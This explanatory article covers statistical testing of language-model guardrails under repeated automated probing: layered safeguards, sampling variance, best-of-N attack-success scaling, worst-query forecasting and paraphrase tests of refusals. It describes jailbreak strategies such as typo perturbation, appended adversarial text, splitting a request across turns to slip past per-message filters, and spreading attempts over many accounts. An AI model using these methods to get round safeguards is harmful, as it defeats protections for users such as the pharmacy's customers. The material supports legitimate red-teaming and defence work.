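# Testing language model guardrails against automated high-volume probing

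## What is tested, and why one refusal proves little

A large language model is a program that generates text, and companies use such models in chat windows, coding tools and help desks. A guardrail is any mechanism that stops a deployed model from giving disallowed help: refusals learned in training, filters on input and output, usage limits, and action against accounts. *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, uses the narrower term "misuse safeguards" for technical measures that developers use to keep users from eliciting harmful information or actions.

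*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) describes how benchmarks usually test a model's refusals, by sending each harmful request once and treating the reply as representative. Automated high-volume probing undermines that assumption. A script sends hundreds to millions of queries, varies them by rule or with a second model, and records which ones the system answers. Those records show where the guardrail fails. Attackers use this method, and so do red teams, the people or programs with permission to attack a system to measure its defences.

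For example, an online pharmacy might run a customer-service assistant on a model rented from a large developer. The assistant is allowed to track parcels, explain refunds and say what a product is for. It must not give dosage advice, and refers such questions to a pharmacist. A customer asks how much fever syrup to give a four-year-old.

### The path of one request

| Layer | What it works on | What it can do about the dose question |
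|---|---|---|
| Identity check | One account: sign-up details, payment, proof of profession | Turn the customer away, or grant wider or narrower access |
| Rate limit | A count of requests or tokens (text fragments) per identity and period | Delay or reject the message, whatever its subject |
| Input filter | The latest message, sometimes the conversation so far | Send a fixed refusal before the model runs |
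| Trained refusal | The operator's instructions and the conversation | Decline and point to a pharmacist |
| Output filter | The drafted answer, with or without the question | Withhold or rewrite the answer |
| Logging | Whatever the operator chooses to keep | Nothing at the time; it supplies the later review |
| Account review | One account's history, or patterns across all accounts | Warn, restrict or ban, after the answer has gone out |

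The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* distinguishes access, system and maintenance safeguards. The identity check is an access safeguard because it can keep a person from using the system at all. The filters and the trained refusal are system safeguards, which apply to people who already have access. Maintenance safeguards keep the other two kinds effective over time.

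The input filter is usually a guard model, a separate classifier that judges whether a text is unsafe. According to *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), the most common arrangement is to block the incoming message with a fixed refusal. The paper also tested two alternatives: adding a caution to the model's instructions and letting it answer, and rewriting a harmful answer afterwards. A filter that reads only the latest message can miss a request whose meaning depends on earlier ones. The customer can name the syrup in one message, give the child's age in the next, and then ask "and how many millilitres?", which doesn't mention medicine. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) therefore recommends that filters take the conversation history into account. Output filters have the same weakness if they see the answer without the question, since "five, twice a day" is recognisable as a dose only to a reader who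 knows what the customer asked.

Large developers use more of these layers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which documents the company's flagship model, describes a fast classifier that scans all conversations for biological, chemical and cybersecurity topics. It passes flagged conversations to a slower model, which decides whether to block the response. For higher-risk uses, further classifiers monitor GPT-6 Astra's internal activations while it writes. If the activations suggest harmful content, the system pauses the output until a separate check is complete. Accounts that cross a risk threshold may face deeper automated review and sometimes human review, which can lead to anything from extra monitoring to a ban.

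OpenAI also refuses requests more readily from accounts it assesses as higher risk, so the layers affect one another. A tester who has asked many forbidden questions from one account may get refusals that a new customer would not, and will overrate the guardrail if they keep using that account.

The pharmacy can tell its customers apart, but the developer may see only the pharmacy, because all the customers' messages arrive under a single key. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, advises businesses that build on them to consider requiring sign-up and to throttle or suspend repeat offenders. These businesses can also choose to send a hashed identifier for each end user. OpenAI offers a similar field, which it says lets it act against one end user without affecting the rest of a harmless application. Without an identifier, it is hard to pick out one prober among ten thousand customers,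 and suspending the key would cut off the whole pharmacy.

Some activity, such as automated influence operations, may look like a violation only in aggregate. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company looks for such activity by summarising individual interactions and then analysing the summaries for concerns about an account.

### Why anyone sends ten thousand queries

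Probing traffic can serve three different aims. The most familiar is to find a wording that gets past the guardrails, which testers call a jailbreak. The script rephrases the dose question until the assistant answers. One success is enough, because the attacker can reuse the wording.

Someone who wants to map the system is less interested in any single answer. Their script tries different medicines, languages and tasks, and a refusal is as informative as a reply because both help show what the system will and won't answer. They may also map what the system is able to do, such as whether the assistant can open a customer's order history.

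Harvesting means collecting a model's outputs in bulk to train another model. A competitor might collect fifty thousand well-written explanations of refund rules, all of them allowed. Filters that judge messages one at a time can't detect this, so only volume limits and detection across queries and accounts can counter it.

From the server's side the three look much alike: scripted, varied, fast and large. The pharmacy's own nightly test suite looks like that too.

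How much one guardrail failure matters depends on the harm. A single answer that gives the wrong dose can hurt a child. For biological weapons, OpenAI expects threat actors to rely on persistent probing, but it worries less about one response that slips past one layer of safeguards. It hypothesizes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. A tester therefore has to define failure for the harm in question before measuring how often it occurs.

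Four questions then organise the tests:

- Does the decision hold when the wording changes?
- How fast does the risk of a harmful answer grow with the number of attempts?
- How many attempts does the system allow?
- Does it notice the pattern?

A filter's failure rate has to be considered together with the limits on how often someone can try. Suppose the dose filter fails on average once in ten thousand tries. With a limit of twenty questions a day, one customer would need about 500 days to make that many attempts. With a thousand accounts, the same person would need half a day. Effort can also be measured in time. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on a set of filters from Anthropic, reports how often and how quickly human red-teamers found a weakness over more than 1,700 hours of trying.

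### Testing a part and testing the whole

RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, distinguishes the model (the trained neural network) from the system someone builds by integrating it. Many published safety scores describe the model alone. OpenAI ran its main jailbreak evaluations on Astra without the production safeguards and says that they measure only one layer of robustness. One of them is already a high-volume test of the model alone, because the model passes only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all *n* attacks. In separate exercises, OpenAI attacked the model together with its safeguards.

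A tester of the pharmacy's assistant needs to test the whole system to find out what customers can obtain, and the separate components to find out what to repair. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) points out that much jailbreak research leaves out the filters that real products have. It therefore counts an attack as successful only if it passes both the input and output filters and still yields harmful text. But a score for the combined system does not show which layer was responsible for the result. *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a safety framework for small language models, reports a moderation result of 88.0% with input and output checks both switched on, and cautions that the figure does not describe the input check alone.

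### Missed harm and false refusal

A guardrail can fail in two ways. Missed harm means disallowed help reaches the user, as when the assistant states a dose. False refusal means the assistant declines a harmless request, such as a question about whether the bottle comes with a measuring spoon. An assistant that refused everything would pass every test for missed harm, so a test has to include harmless requests, preferably ones that resemble the forbidden kind.

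Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, measured both errors on a small but complete system. They put Jev, a model that returns the probability that a text is harmful, around a small open language model and sent the system 720 prompts labelled harmful and 250 harmless prompts that sound alarming. In one set-up, Jev blocked every prompt it scored at 0.5 or more. In another, it blocked only the prompts with the highest scores and reviewed the answers to those in an uncertain middle range.

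| Set-up | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 527 of 720 (73.2%) | 3 of 250 (1.2%) |
| With input filter | 17 of 720 (2.4%) | 27 of 250 (10.8%) |
| With input filter and review of doubtful answers | 40 of 720 (5.6%) | 10 of 250 (4.0%) |

Tested on its own, the input filter Jev ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost perfectly, with an average precision of 0.997. Inside the full system, it still increased false refusals ninefold at the 0.5 threshold. Cognetti and Krishnamachari recorded where each request stopped, so they could trace 24 of the 27 false refusals to the filter and three to the language model. The results also depended on which prompts were used. With the filter in place, the system answered 0.4% of the prompts in one harmful set and 7.5% in the other.

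The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. The researchers used a list of 14 phrases to identify refusals by the model, and counted anything not refused or blocked as "answered". One of them read 40 supposedly harmful answers from the unfiltered model and found that six were safe.

The same tension appears in much larger systems. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra with safeguards on. According to OpenAI, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio had marked for refusal, up from 66.2% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the share of benign requests it allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claims that Astra improved on both errors. That may hold over the company's general test set, but in biology Astra wrongly refused more benign requests than its predecessor. For cybersecurity, Axios' *OpenAI to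 limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards may mistakenly flag legitimate activity.

### The same prompt, different answers

Even with the wording, the account and the layers held fixed, a second attempt can end differently from the first. At each step a language model gives every possible next token a score, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to those weights. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the front-runner. With scores $z_i$ and temperature $T$, the probability of token $i$ is

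$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the assistant's reply to the dose question can open in only two ways, one leading to a refusal and the other to an answer, and the refusal scores 3 points higher. At temperature 1, the model picks the answer about once in 21 draws, and at temperature 0.5, about once in 400. In the limit of zero temperature, it always picks the higher-scoring opening, which engineers call greedy decoding. Because each token influences the ones after it, a single unlikely draw near the start can change the whole reply.

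Larsen measured how often this changes a safety decision. He ran 876 harmful prompts on four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each per model, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another language model labeled each reply as refusal, partial help or compliance. Between 18% and 28% of prompts, depending on the model, received more than one label. Among runs at the same temperature, the average share was 7.8% at temperature zero and 19.4% at temperature 1. Rates varied widely by topic. On Llama 3.1 8B, the model he examined most closely, nearly nine in ten copyright requests received more than one label, while none of the 15 self-harm requests did. A single run on that model matched the majority label for 98.7% of prompts at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature 1.

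Some of this variation comes from partial answers and from the judge. When Larsen merged the three labels into two, the average share of prompts that changed label fell from 24.9% to between 11.4% and 17.8%, depending on which of the two labels he gave partial answers. He tested bare models of modest size, and it is not yet known whether larger models are more consistent.

The 7.8% at temperature zero looks odd, since greedy decoding should give the same reply every time. Judge errors explain part of it, and rounding probably explains much of the rest. Computers round when they add, so the order of additions can change the last digits of a sum. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server processes each request in a batch with other users' requests, and that a change in the batch's size or shape can change the order of the calculation. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning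 Buy?* (2026), these small differences can change which token is chosen when the top two scores are close. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that, in sampling above temperature zero, the effect was negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding therefore has little effect on requests the model refuses with near certainty, but it can change the outcome for borderline ones.

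Hosted models add further uncertainty. A provider may silently put a new version behind an old name, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes, so last month's refusal may have come from a different model. Testers also can't always choose the temperature. The *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many models, states that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting. On such a model, a script that sets the temperature to zero still gets ordinary sampling, and the tester can only estimate how often each answer occurs from repeated runs.

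## How the chance of failure grows with repeated attempts

### What a clean run shows

Suppose the pharmacy's tester sends the assistant 3,000 dosage questions and gets 3,000 refusals. The true failure rate may still be above zero. If it is $p$ and the trials are independent, a clean run of $n$ trials has probability $(1-p)^n$. At 95% confidence, the tester can rule out every rate that would make such a run less than 5% likely. Solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives the upper bound

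$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this result the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.1%, or one failure per thousand questions. To support the rate of one in ten thousand used in the earlier dose filter example, the tester would need 30,000 clean trials.

When a short test finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be much higher than after a long test with the same result. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) sampled answers from Phi-4, an open model, to a question about making an explosive, and counted an answer as harmful if it named any of three ingredients. At low temperatures, the samples contained no harmful answers, but the 95% confidence interval for the probability of one extended to 26.4%. A dozen trials with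 no harmful answers would give about the same upper limit in the two-sided interval the paper uses. In one of these settings, the paper's method gave a lower bound of about $4 \times 10^{-34}$ on the probability. A harmful answer was therefore possible, but a bound that small is no evidence that anyone would ever see one.

The rule of three also needs independent trials, and rewordings of one question are not independent. A model that refuses one wording will probably refuse the next, so the second refusal adds less information than the first. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of an estimate:

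$$1 + (m-1)r$$

Here $m$ is the number of trials in each cluster and $r$ is the correlation between trials in the same cluster. If the 3,000 trials are 300 questions in 10 wordings each, and $r$ is 0.5, the design effect is 5.5. The 3,000 trials are equivalent to about 545 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.55%. If all ten wordings of a question always got the same decision, $r$ would be 1 and the bound would be 1%.

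This correction is rough because the design effect describes variance, not the chance of a run without failures. Such a run also gives no estimate of $r$, so the tester has to take $r$ from a weaker version of the system that did fail, or state the bound for several values of $r$.

### One request, ten thousand times

The elicitation probability is the chance that one sampled answer to a given prompt shows the unwanted behaviour. If this probability is $p$, the chance of at least one such answer in $N$ independent attempts is $1-(1-p)^N$. When $p$ is one in a thousand, that chance is 1% for ten attempts, 63% for a thousand and 99% for five thousand.

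Many prompts that look safe have a small chance of eliciting a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five open models. For each request, they took one greedy answer and then sampled 10,000 more at temperature 1. A classifier scored every answer for harm.

| Model | Requests answered harmfully in one greedy answer | Requests answered harmfully at least once in 10,000 samples |
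|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Part of the gap between the columns comes from the change in decoding method, but Angell and colleagues also saw the share rise steadily as they drew more samples. The right-hand column is also sensitive to the judge's errors, since mistaking one refusal in 10,000 for an answer is enough to count a request as answered. The models are small and ran without filters, so the percentages don't apply to a commercial product.

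Other researchers recommend far fewer samples. Larsen found that the majority label of three answers from Llama 3.1 8B matched that of 20 answers for 95% of prompts. According to *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), estimates of a prompt's failure probability settle after about 20 to 50 samples. These sample sizes are enough to find a model's usual behaviour or measure fairly common failures, but they provide little information about rare ones. After 50 samples with no failures, the rule of three still allows a failure rate of up to 6%. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) took 100 samples per configuration and found failures even with fixed prompts and cautious settings. It warns that tests with three samples or fewer understate the risk.

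### From one request to a test set

Researchers reported in 2024 that attack success keeps rising as a script tries more variants of the same request. The usual measure is the attack success rate at N (ASR@N), the share of harmful requests in a set that the system answers at least once within $N$ attempts each.

Some requests may succeed almost at once, while others may fail for thousands of attempts. Because of this variation, putting the average success rate of a single attempt into $1-(1-p)^N$ gives the wrong result. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, therefore give each request its own success probability $\theta$ and describe the spread of these probabilities with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Its mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$,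 and a small $\alpha$ means that many requests have success probabilities close to zero.

For one request, $N$ attempts all fail with probability $(1-\theta)^N$. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives an exact formula for the share of requests that survive:

$$1-\text{ASR@}N = \prod_{j=0}^{N-1}\frac{\beta+j}{\alpha+\beta+j}$$

Each factor in this product is the chance that the next attempt fails on a request that has already withstood $j$ attempts.

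Feng and colleagues used $\alpha=0.4$ and $\beta=4$ in their simulations. With these values, a first attempt succeeds 9.1% of the time on average. After ten failed attempts on a request, the next one has a 2.8% chance of success, and after a hundred failures the chance is 0.4%. The chance falls because the easy requests have already succeeded and those that remain were hard from the start, not because the model has become safer.

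| Attempts per request | ASR@N with $\alpha=0.4$, $\beta=4$ | ASR@N if every request had the same 9.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 40.7% | 61.4% |
| 100 | 73.6% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 89.4% | over 99.99% |

The 61.4% is correct for an attacker who picks ten requests at random, tries each once and needs only one to work. Each attempt then uses a new request, so the average applies. A test report should therefore state whether it counts attempts per request or attempts in total.

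For large $N$ the exact formula simplifies to a power law:

$$1-\text{ASR@}N \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

The symbol $\Gamma$ stands for the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-whole numbers. With $\alpha=0.4$, each tenfold increase in attempts leaves about 40% of the surviving requests unbroken. In the table, the surviving share falls from 26.4% at 100 attempts to 10.6% at 1,000. With $\alpha=1$, a tenth would survive each tenfold increase.

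Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, had already explained where such a power law comes from. They reanalysed jailbreak data on 159 harmful prompts for Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama models. For each prompt, the chance that $N$ attempts would all fail fell exponentially with $N$, as $(1-\theta)^N$ predicts. Averaged over prompts, this chance fell much more slowly for most of the models, because a few very hard prompts accounted for most of what remained. The researchers also proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law only if the distribution of success probabilities has a power-law shape near zero, as the Beta distribution does. The exception in the data was Llama 3 8B, which every prompt broke within the sampling budget. It therefore had no group of very hard prompts, and its average success rate approached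 100% faster than any power law.

At very large $N$, ASR@N thus depends on the hardest requests, which testers know least about. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) analyzes the case in which every request has at least some minimum, nonzero chance of an unsafe answer. Growth then changes from a power law to an exponential, and the remaining requests soon get unsafe answers too. Feng and colleagues consider the opposite case, in which the system never answers a share $\pi$ of the requests, for example because a filter always blocks them. ASR@N then levels off at $1-\pi$. A hundred attempts per request can't distinguish a success probability of zero from a probability of one in a million, so the same data may fit both a curve that levels off and one that climbs to 100%.

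### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Feng and colleagues turned the Beta model into a forecasting method called SABER ("scaling-aware Best-of-N estimation of risk"). The tester makes $n$ attempts on each request, counts the successes, and uses a maximum-likelihood fit to find the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make those counts most probable.

The paper's simpler baseline uses each request's observed success rate as its true probability of success. This fails for requests with no observed successes. If the true probability is one in a thousand, a hundred attempts will all fail nine times out of ten. The baseline then estimates the chance of success within 1,000 attempts as zero, when it is 63%. SABER avoids this error because it treats a count of zero as compatible with a range of small probabilities.

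The version that usually worked best, the anchored estimator, starts from the measured success rate at $n$ attempts and uses the fit only for the slope:

$$\widehat{\text{ASR@}N} = 1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\hat\alpha}$$

In the worked example, 26.4% of requests survive 100 attempts. Multiplying by $(100/1000)^{0.4}$, about 0.40, leaves 10.5% at 1,000 attempts and gives a forecast of 89.5%, against an exact value of 89.4%. An error in the slope matters more, since a fitted value of 0.3 instead of 0.4 would have given a forecast of 86.8%.

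To test the method, Feng and colleagues ran three automated attacks on GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 159 harmful requests. One attack makes random typographical changes, one appends text written by a trained model, and one uses a reasoning model to rewrite the request. Two judges labelled the results, giving twelve combinations of attack, model and judge. The researchers collected 10,000 attempts per request for each combination to establish the true curve, then applied the method as if they had seen only 100.

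Using these 100 attempts, SABER forecast ASR@1000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline. The introduction to the paper's February 2026 version still gives 1.25, but the abstract gives 1.66, which matches the average of the twelve individual errors. The worst forecast was 82.5%, where the true value was 88.6%. Nine of the twelve forecasts were too low and two were too high. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency to underestimate, which makes models look safer than they are.

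The Beta distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test in nine of the twelve combinations. The other three had borderline results or too many requests that almost always or almost never succeeded. Forecasts for two of these were still within about two points, but the third had the six-point error. The forecasts in this experiment extend the data only tenfold, so their accuracy is little evidence of how accurate a forecast would be for a script that makes a million attempts.

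The fitted parameters also help estimate the design effect, because in a Beta model the correlation between two attempts on the same request is $1/(\alpha+\beta+1)$. The twelve fits imply correlations from about 0.06 to 0.63, and only the appended-text attack on GPT-4.1-mini exceeds 0.5. The correlation of 0.5 in the pharmacy example is therefore high but possible. The correlation depends on the attack and the target, so a tester shouldn't copy it from someone else's study.

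A tester with a fixed number of attempts can either test more requests or make more attempts on each. In simulations with 10,000 attempts, Feng and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ most precisely with about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests. Testing more requests shows more of the spread between easy and hard ones. Once a tester has used all the available requests, the remaining attempts have to be repeats of those requests.

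Data from a live service are less uniform, since some requests arrive once and others fifty times. When Feng and colleagues simulated this by varying the number of attempts per request, the forecast errors grew. With an average of 50 attempts per request, they forecast ASR@200 for the typographical attack on GPT-4.1-mini at 78.3%, while the baseline forecast 63.3% and the true value was 83.3%.

The formula also works in reverse, to estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. From 200 measured attempts per request, SABER predicted that the typographical attack would need 466 attempts per request to succeed on 95% of requests against Llama, and the true number was 484. For the rewriting attack on the same model, it predicted 382 when the true number was 320, an error that would make the system look safer than it is. Microsoft's *SABER*, a free Python package,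 performs both calculations.

### Why rankings reverse

An attack that succeeds more often on the first attempt can fall behind over repeated attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the attack with appended text had an average first-attempt success rate of about 27%, estimated from fitted curves, compared with about 15% for the typographical attack. The typographical attack was ahead by 15 attempts, and after 1,000 it had broken 92.6% of the requests, compared with 75.2% for the attack with appended text.

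This happens because the two attacks' success probabilities vary differently across requests. The appended text works very well on some requests and hardly at all on many others, where repeating it helps little. The typographical attack has a low chance of success on almost every request, but it has almost no chance on fewer of them, so repeated attempts raise its success rate more. The model's $\alpha$ is therefore larger for the typographical attack (0.37) than for the appended text (0.16).

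Rankings of defended models can change in the same way. In the experiment by Angell and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered fewer harmful requests than Qwen2.5-7B at low sample counts and more after about 1,000 samples per request. A buyer who compares two models on one answer per request may pick the one that answers more harmful requests when a script repeats them. The comparison is most useful at the number of attempts the deployed system's limits would allow.

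### Forecasting the worst wording

ASR@N covers requests that the tester already has, but a developer also needs to know about wordings that no one has sent yet. A thousand test queries may all have tiny elicitation probabilities, while one of the hundred thousand queries that users send next month gets past the guardrails half the time.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate that risk from the test queries. They measure the elicitation probability $p$ of each query and convert it into an elicitation score:

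$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

The double logarithm spreads out very small probabilities. One in a million has a score of −2.6, one in a hundred −1.5 and one in two 0.4. Jones and colleagues then use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For a wide range of distributions, the largest of many values approaches one of three shapes. They assume the one called the Gumbel distribution, for which the share $S(\psi)$ of queries above a high score falls along a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

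$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b, \qquad a<0$$

They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set, then extend it to find the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, where $S(\psi)=1/n$. They convert that score back to a probability.

Suppose the pharmacy's tester has 1,000 wordings of dosage questions. One wording in a hundred has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in a thousand has at least one in ten thousand. Between these two thresholds, the natural logarithm of the probability shrinks in magnitude by a third, from −13.8 to −9.2. If the tail is Gumbel, it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in wordings. The tester should then expect the worst of 10,000 wordings to succeed about once in 460 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60.

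Jones and colleagues call the highest elicitation probability among $n$ queries the worst-query risk. They also forecast the aggregate risk, which is the chance that at least one harmful answer appears when each query gets a single answer:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

The aggregate risk can be high even if no single query is dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

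For their misuse tests, the researchers took 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents and had a model write 100,000 queries for each. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. Sampling enough answers would have taken a lot of compute, so they mostly computed the probability of one specific harmful sentence directly from the target model.

Forecasts of the worst-query risk for 90,000 queries, made from 900 queries, were within one order of magnitude of the true value 86% of the time. Over all combinations of test and deployment size, the share was 72%. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the forecasts outside that range must often have been far off. Most of these errors concern very small probabilities, and in absolute terms they averaged less than 0.02. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time,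 compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to all the queries instead of only the top ten. For aggregate risk, the average error with 1,000 test queries was 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the log-normal curve.

In a smaller experiment closer to what a guardrail tester needs, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a telltale keyword. Their forecasts of worst-query risk were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. When no test query reached an elicitation probability of 0.5 but a later one did, the method predicted this 75% of the time. The keyword can appear in a useless answer, so this measure too only approximates harmful help.

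Red teams can use the forecasts to decide where to spend their computing budget. Jones and colleagues asked whether a cheap model writing many attack queries would find a worse query than an expensive model writing few. Their forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

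### What later work adds

All of these models date from 2024. Later researchers have kept using elicitation probabilities and mostly worked on measuring them with less computation. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They add a vector to the model's internal activations that makes harmful answers more likely, sample from this altered model, and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model is to write it. If half of the altered model's answers are harmful and the original is 5,000 times less likely to produce each of them, the original's estimated chance of a harmful answer is 1 in 10,000.

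This method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in ten thousand. It needs access to the model's activations and token probabilities, so a developer can use it on its own model, but an outside tester of a hosted service usually can't. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also offers estimates for single rare events and suggests using them as inputs to the forecasts by Jones and colleagues.

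Angell and colleagues also found that extreme-value forecasts could predict both average and worst-case harm on new queries. This supports the approach on a second group of models, though again only small open ones. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) assumes the Gumbel method works and fine-tunes models to make their worst cases easier to forecast.

Developers can also estimate failure rates by simulating realistic traffic, as OpenAI does before deployment. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that such simulations lose resolution once a behaviour is rare enough. There is little evidence on current flagship models behind their production filters. Feng and colleagues say they left out the most expensive frontier models because of cost.

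### When the assumptions fail

The formulas assume that repeated attempts at one request are independent. On a live service, account risk ratings such as OpenAI's can make them dependent, because a run of forbidden questions may lower the chance that the next one succeeds. A curve measured on the model alone would then overstate what one account can obtain. Dependence can also increase the harm. If a faulty update switches off the dose filter for an afternoon, thousands of attempts succeed together, and a test run with no failures the week before would not have revealed that risk.

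The forecasts also assume that future queries resemble the test queries. Feng and colleagues describe their fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as properties of one set of requests, one attack, one target and one judge. When they fitted the model on 80 of the 159 requests, the average error rose only from 1.7 to 2.1 points, and with 40 it was 2.9. The method therefore tolerates a smaller sample of the same kind of request, but a new kind could have quite different parameters. Angell and colleagues found that even ordinary rewrites of a query can shift its elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past usage or a small beta test, but this helps only while users keep asking similar things.

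An attacker who learns is harder to model. Jones and colleagues limit their misuse forecasts to adversaries who don't adapt, and SABER treats every attempt as a fresh draw from the same attack. A person who reads the refusals and adjusts the next message can raise the success probability, and can reuse a successful wording on other requests. Since such an attacker could always just repeat the same attack, a forecast for plain repetition is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of what they can achieve.

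Testers can search for failures directly with a program that optimises prompts against the system. Jones and colleagues caution that this search may find failures so rare that no user would ever encounter them, and may miss common ones by trying the wrong prompts.

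## Testing whether refusals hold under paraphrase

After the pharmacy's assistant refuses a dosage question, a tester still needs to check whether it refuses the same question in other words. A script can write thousands of wordings, and labelling the correct decision for each by hand would take too long. Metamorphic testing, a method from software engineering, removes most of the labelling. The tester changes the input in a way that shouldn't matter and checks that the result stays the same.

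Programmers use this method when they have no test oracle, an independent way of knowing the right output. For example, few people know the sine of 1.234, but the sine of any angle $x$ equals the sine of $\pi - x$. A program that returns different values for the two therefore contains an error, even if nobody knows which value is wrong. *Metamorphic Testing* (2020), the online edition of a 1998 technical report, proposed building new tests in this way from tests that a program has already passed, since passing them can leave errors undetected.

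The same reasoning applies to the assistant. Suppose it refuses "How much fever syrup can I give a four-year-old?" but answers "What's the right amount of fever syrup for a child of four?" The tester can tell that at least one of those decisions is wrong without deciding which.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to language software with a tool called CheckList. Its invariance tests change something irrelevant, such as a place name, and check that the output stays the same. Its directional tests make a change with a known effect. For instance, adding an insult to a customer's tweet shouldn't make a program rate the tweet as more positive. Google's commercial service for rating the tone of a text failed 20.8% of the tests that swapped place names and 34.6% of those that added a negative phrase.

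*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) introduced 29 functional tests for hate speech detectors. Some test cases share words with hateful texts but are clearly not hateful. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which extends the tests to ten languages, includes replies that quote hate speech in order to oppose it. A detector that reacts only to words fails these cases. *MTTM* (2023) applied metamorphic testing to content moderation software by editing toxic texts in ways that kept them toxic. Up to 83.9% of its test cases exposed an error in Google's product, up to 82.5% in Huawei's and up to 51% in Baidu's.

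### Building a paraphrase cluster

A paraphrase cluster is a set of prompts with the same intent and different wording. The tester builds each cluster from a seed request, ideally taken from the operator's own rules or from real traffic. The tester removes duplicates and records what the system should do with each seed. The tester can compare decisions without this label, but later readers need it to tell whether an inconsistent system refused too much or too little.

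The tester next chooses which kinds of rewording to use. *Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents AUGMENT, a framework for producing paraphrases that resemble the language of real users. The tester picks a group of users and turns knowledge about how they write into explicit rules. A language model then applies one kind of change at a time. If a decision changes, the tester knows what kind of edit caused it, which is hard to tell after a free rewrite. Chataigner and colleagues tried five kinds of change: different prepositions, synonyms, a switch between active and passive voice, formal style, and African American English.

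Each paraphrase then has to pass three checks in AUGMENT:

- **Adherence:** the text contains the requested change and no others.
- **Meaning:** the text still means the same as the original.
- **Realism:** a real user might plausibly write it.

Software can approximate all three. A common tool for comparing meaning is the sentence embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as their directions diverge. AUGMENT assesses realism with perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. A refusal test also needs an upper limit on shared wording, because a near-copy of the seed shows very little about whether the refusal holds under paraphrase.

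People still have to review paraphrases written by models. Chataigner and colleagues had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 paraphrase 120 short passages from BBQ, a benchmark for social stereotypes. Annotators judged every paraphrase, and many failed at least one check.

| Kind of change | Valid paraphrases from GPT-4o | Valid paraphrases from DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
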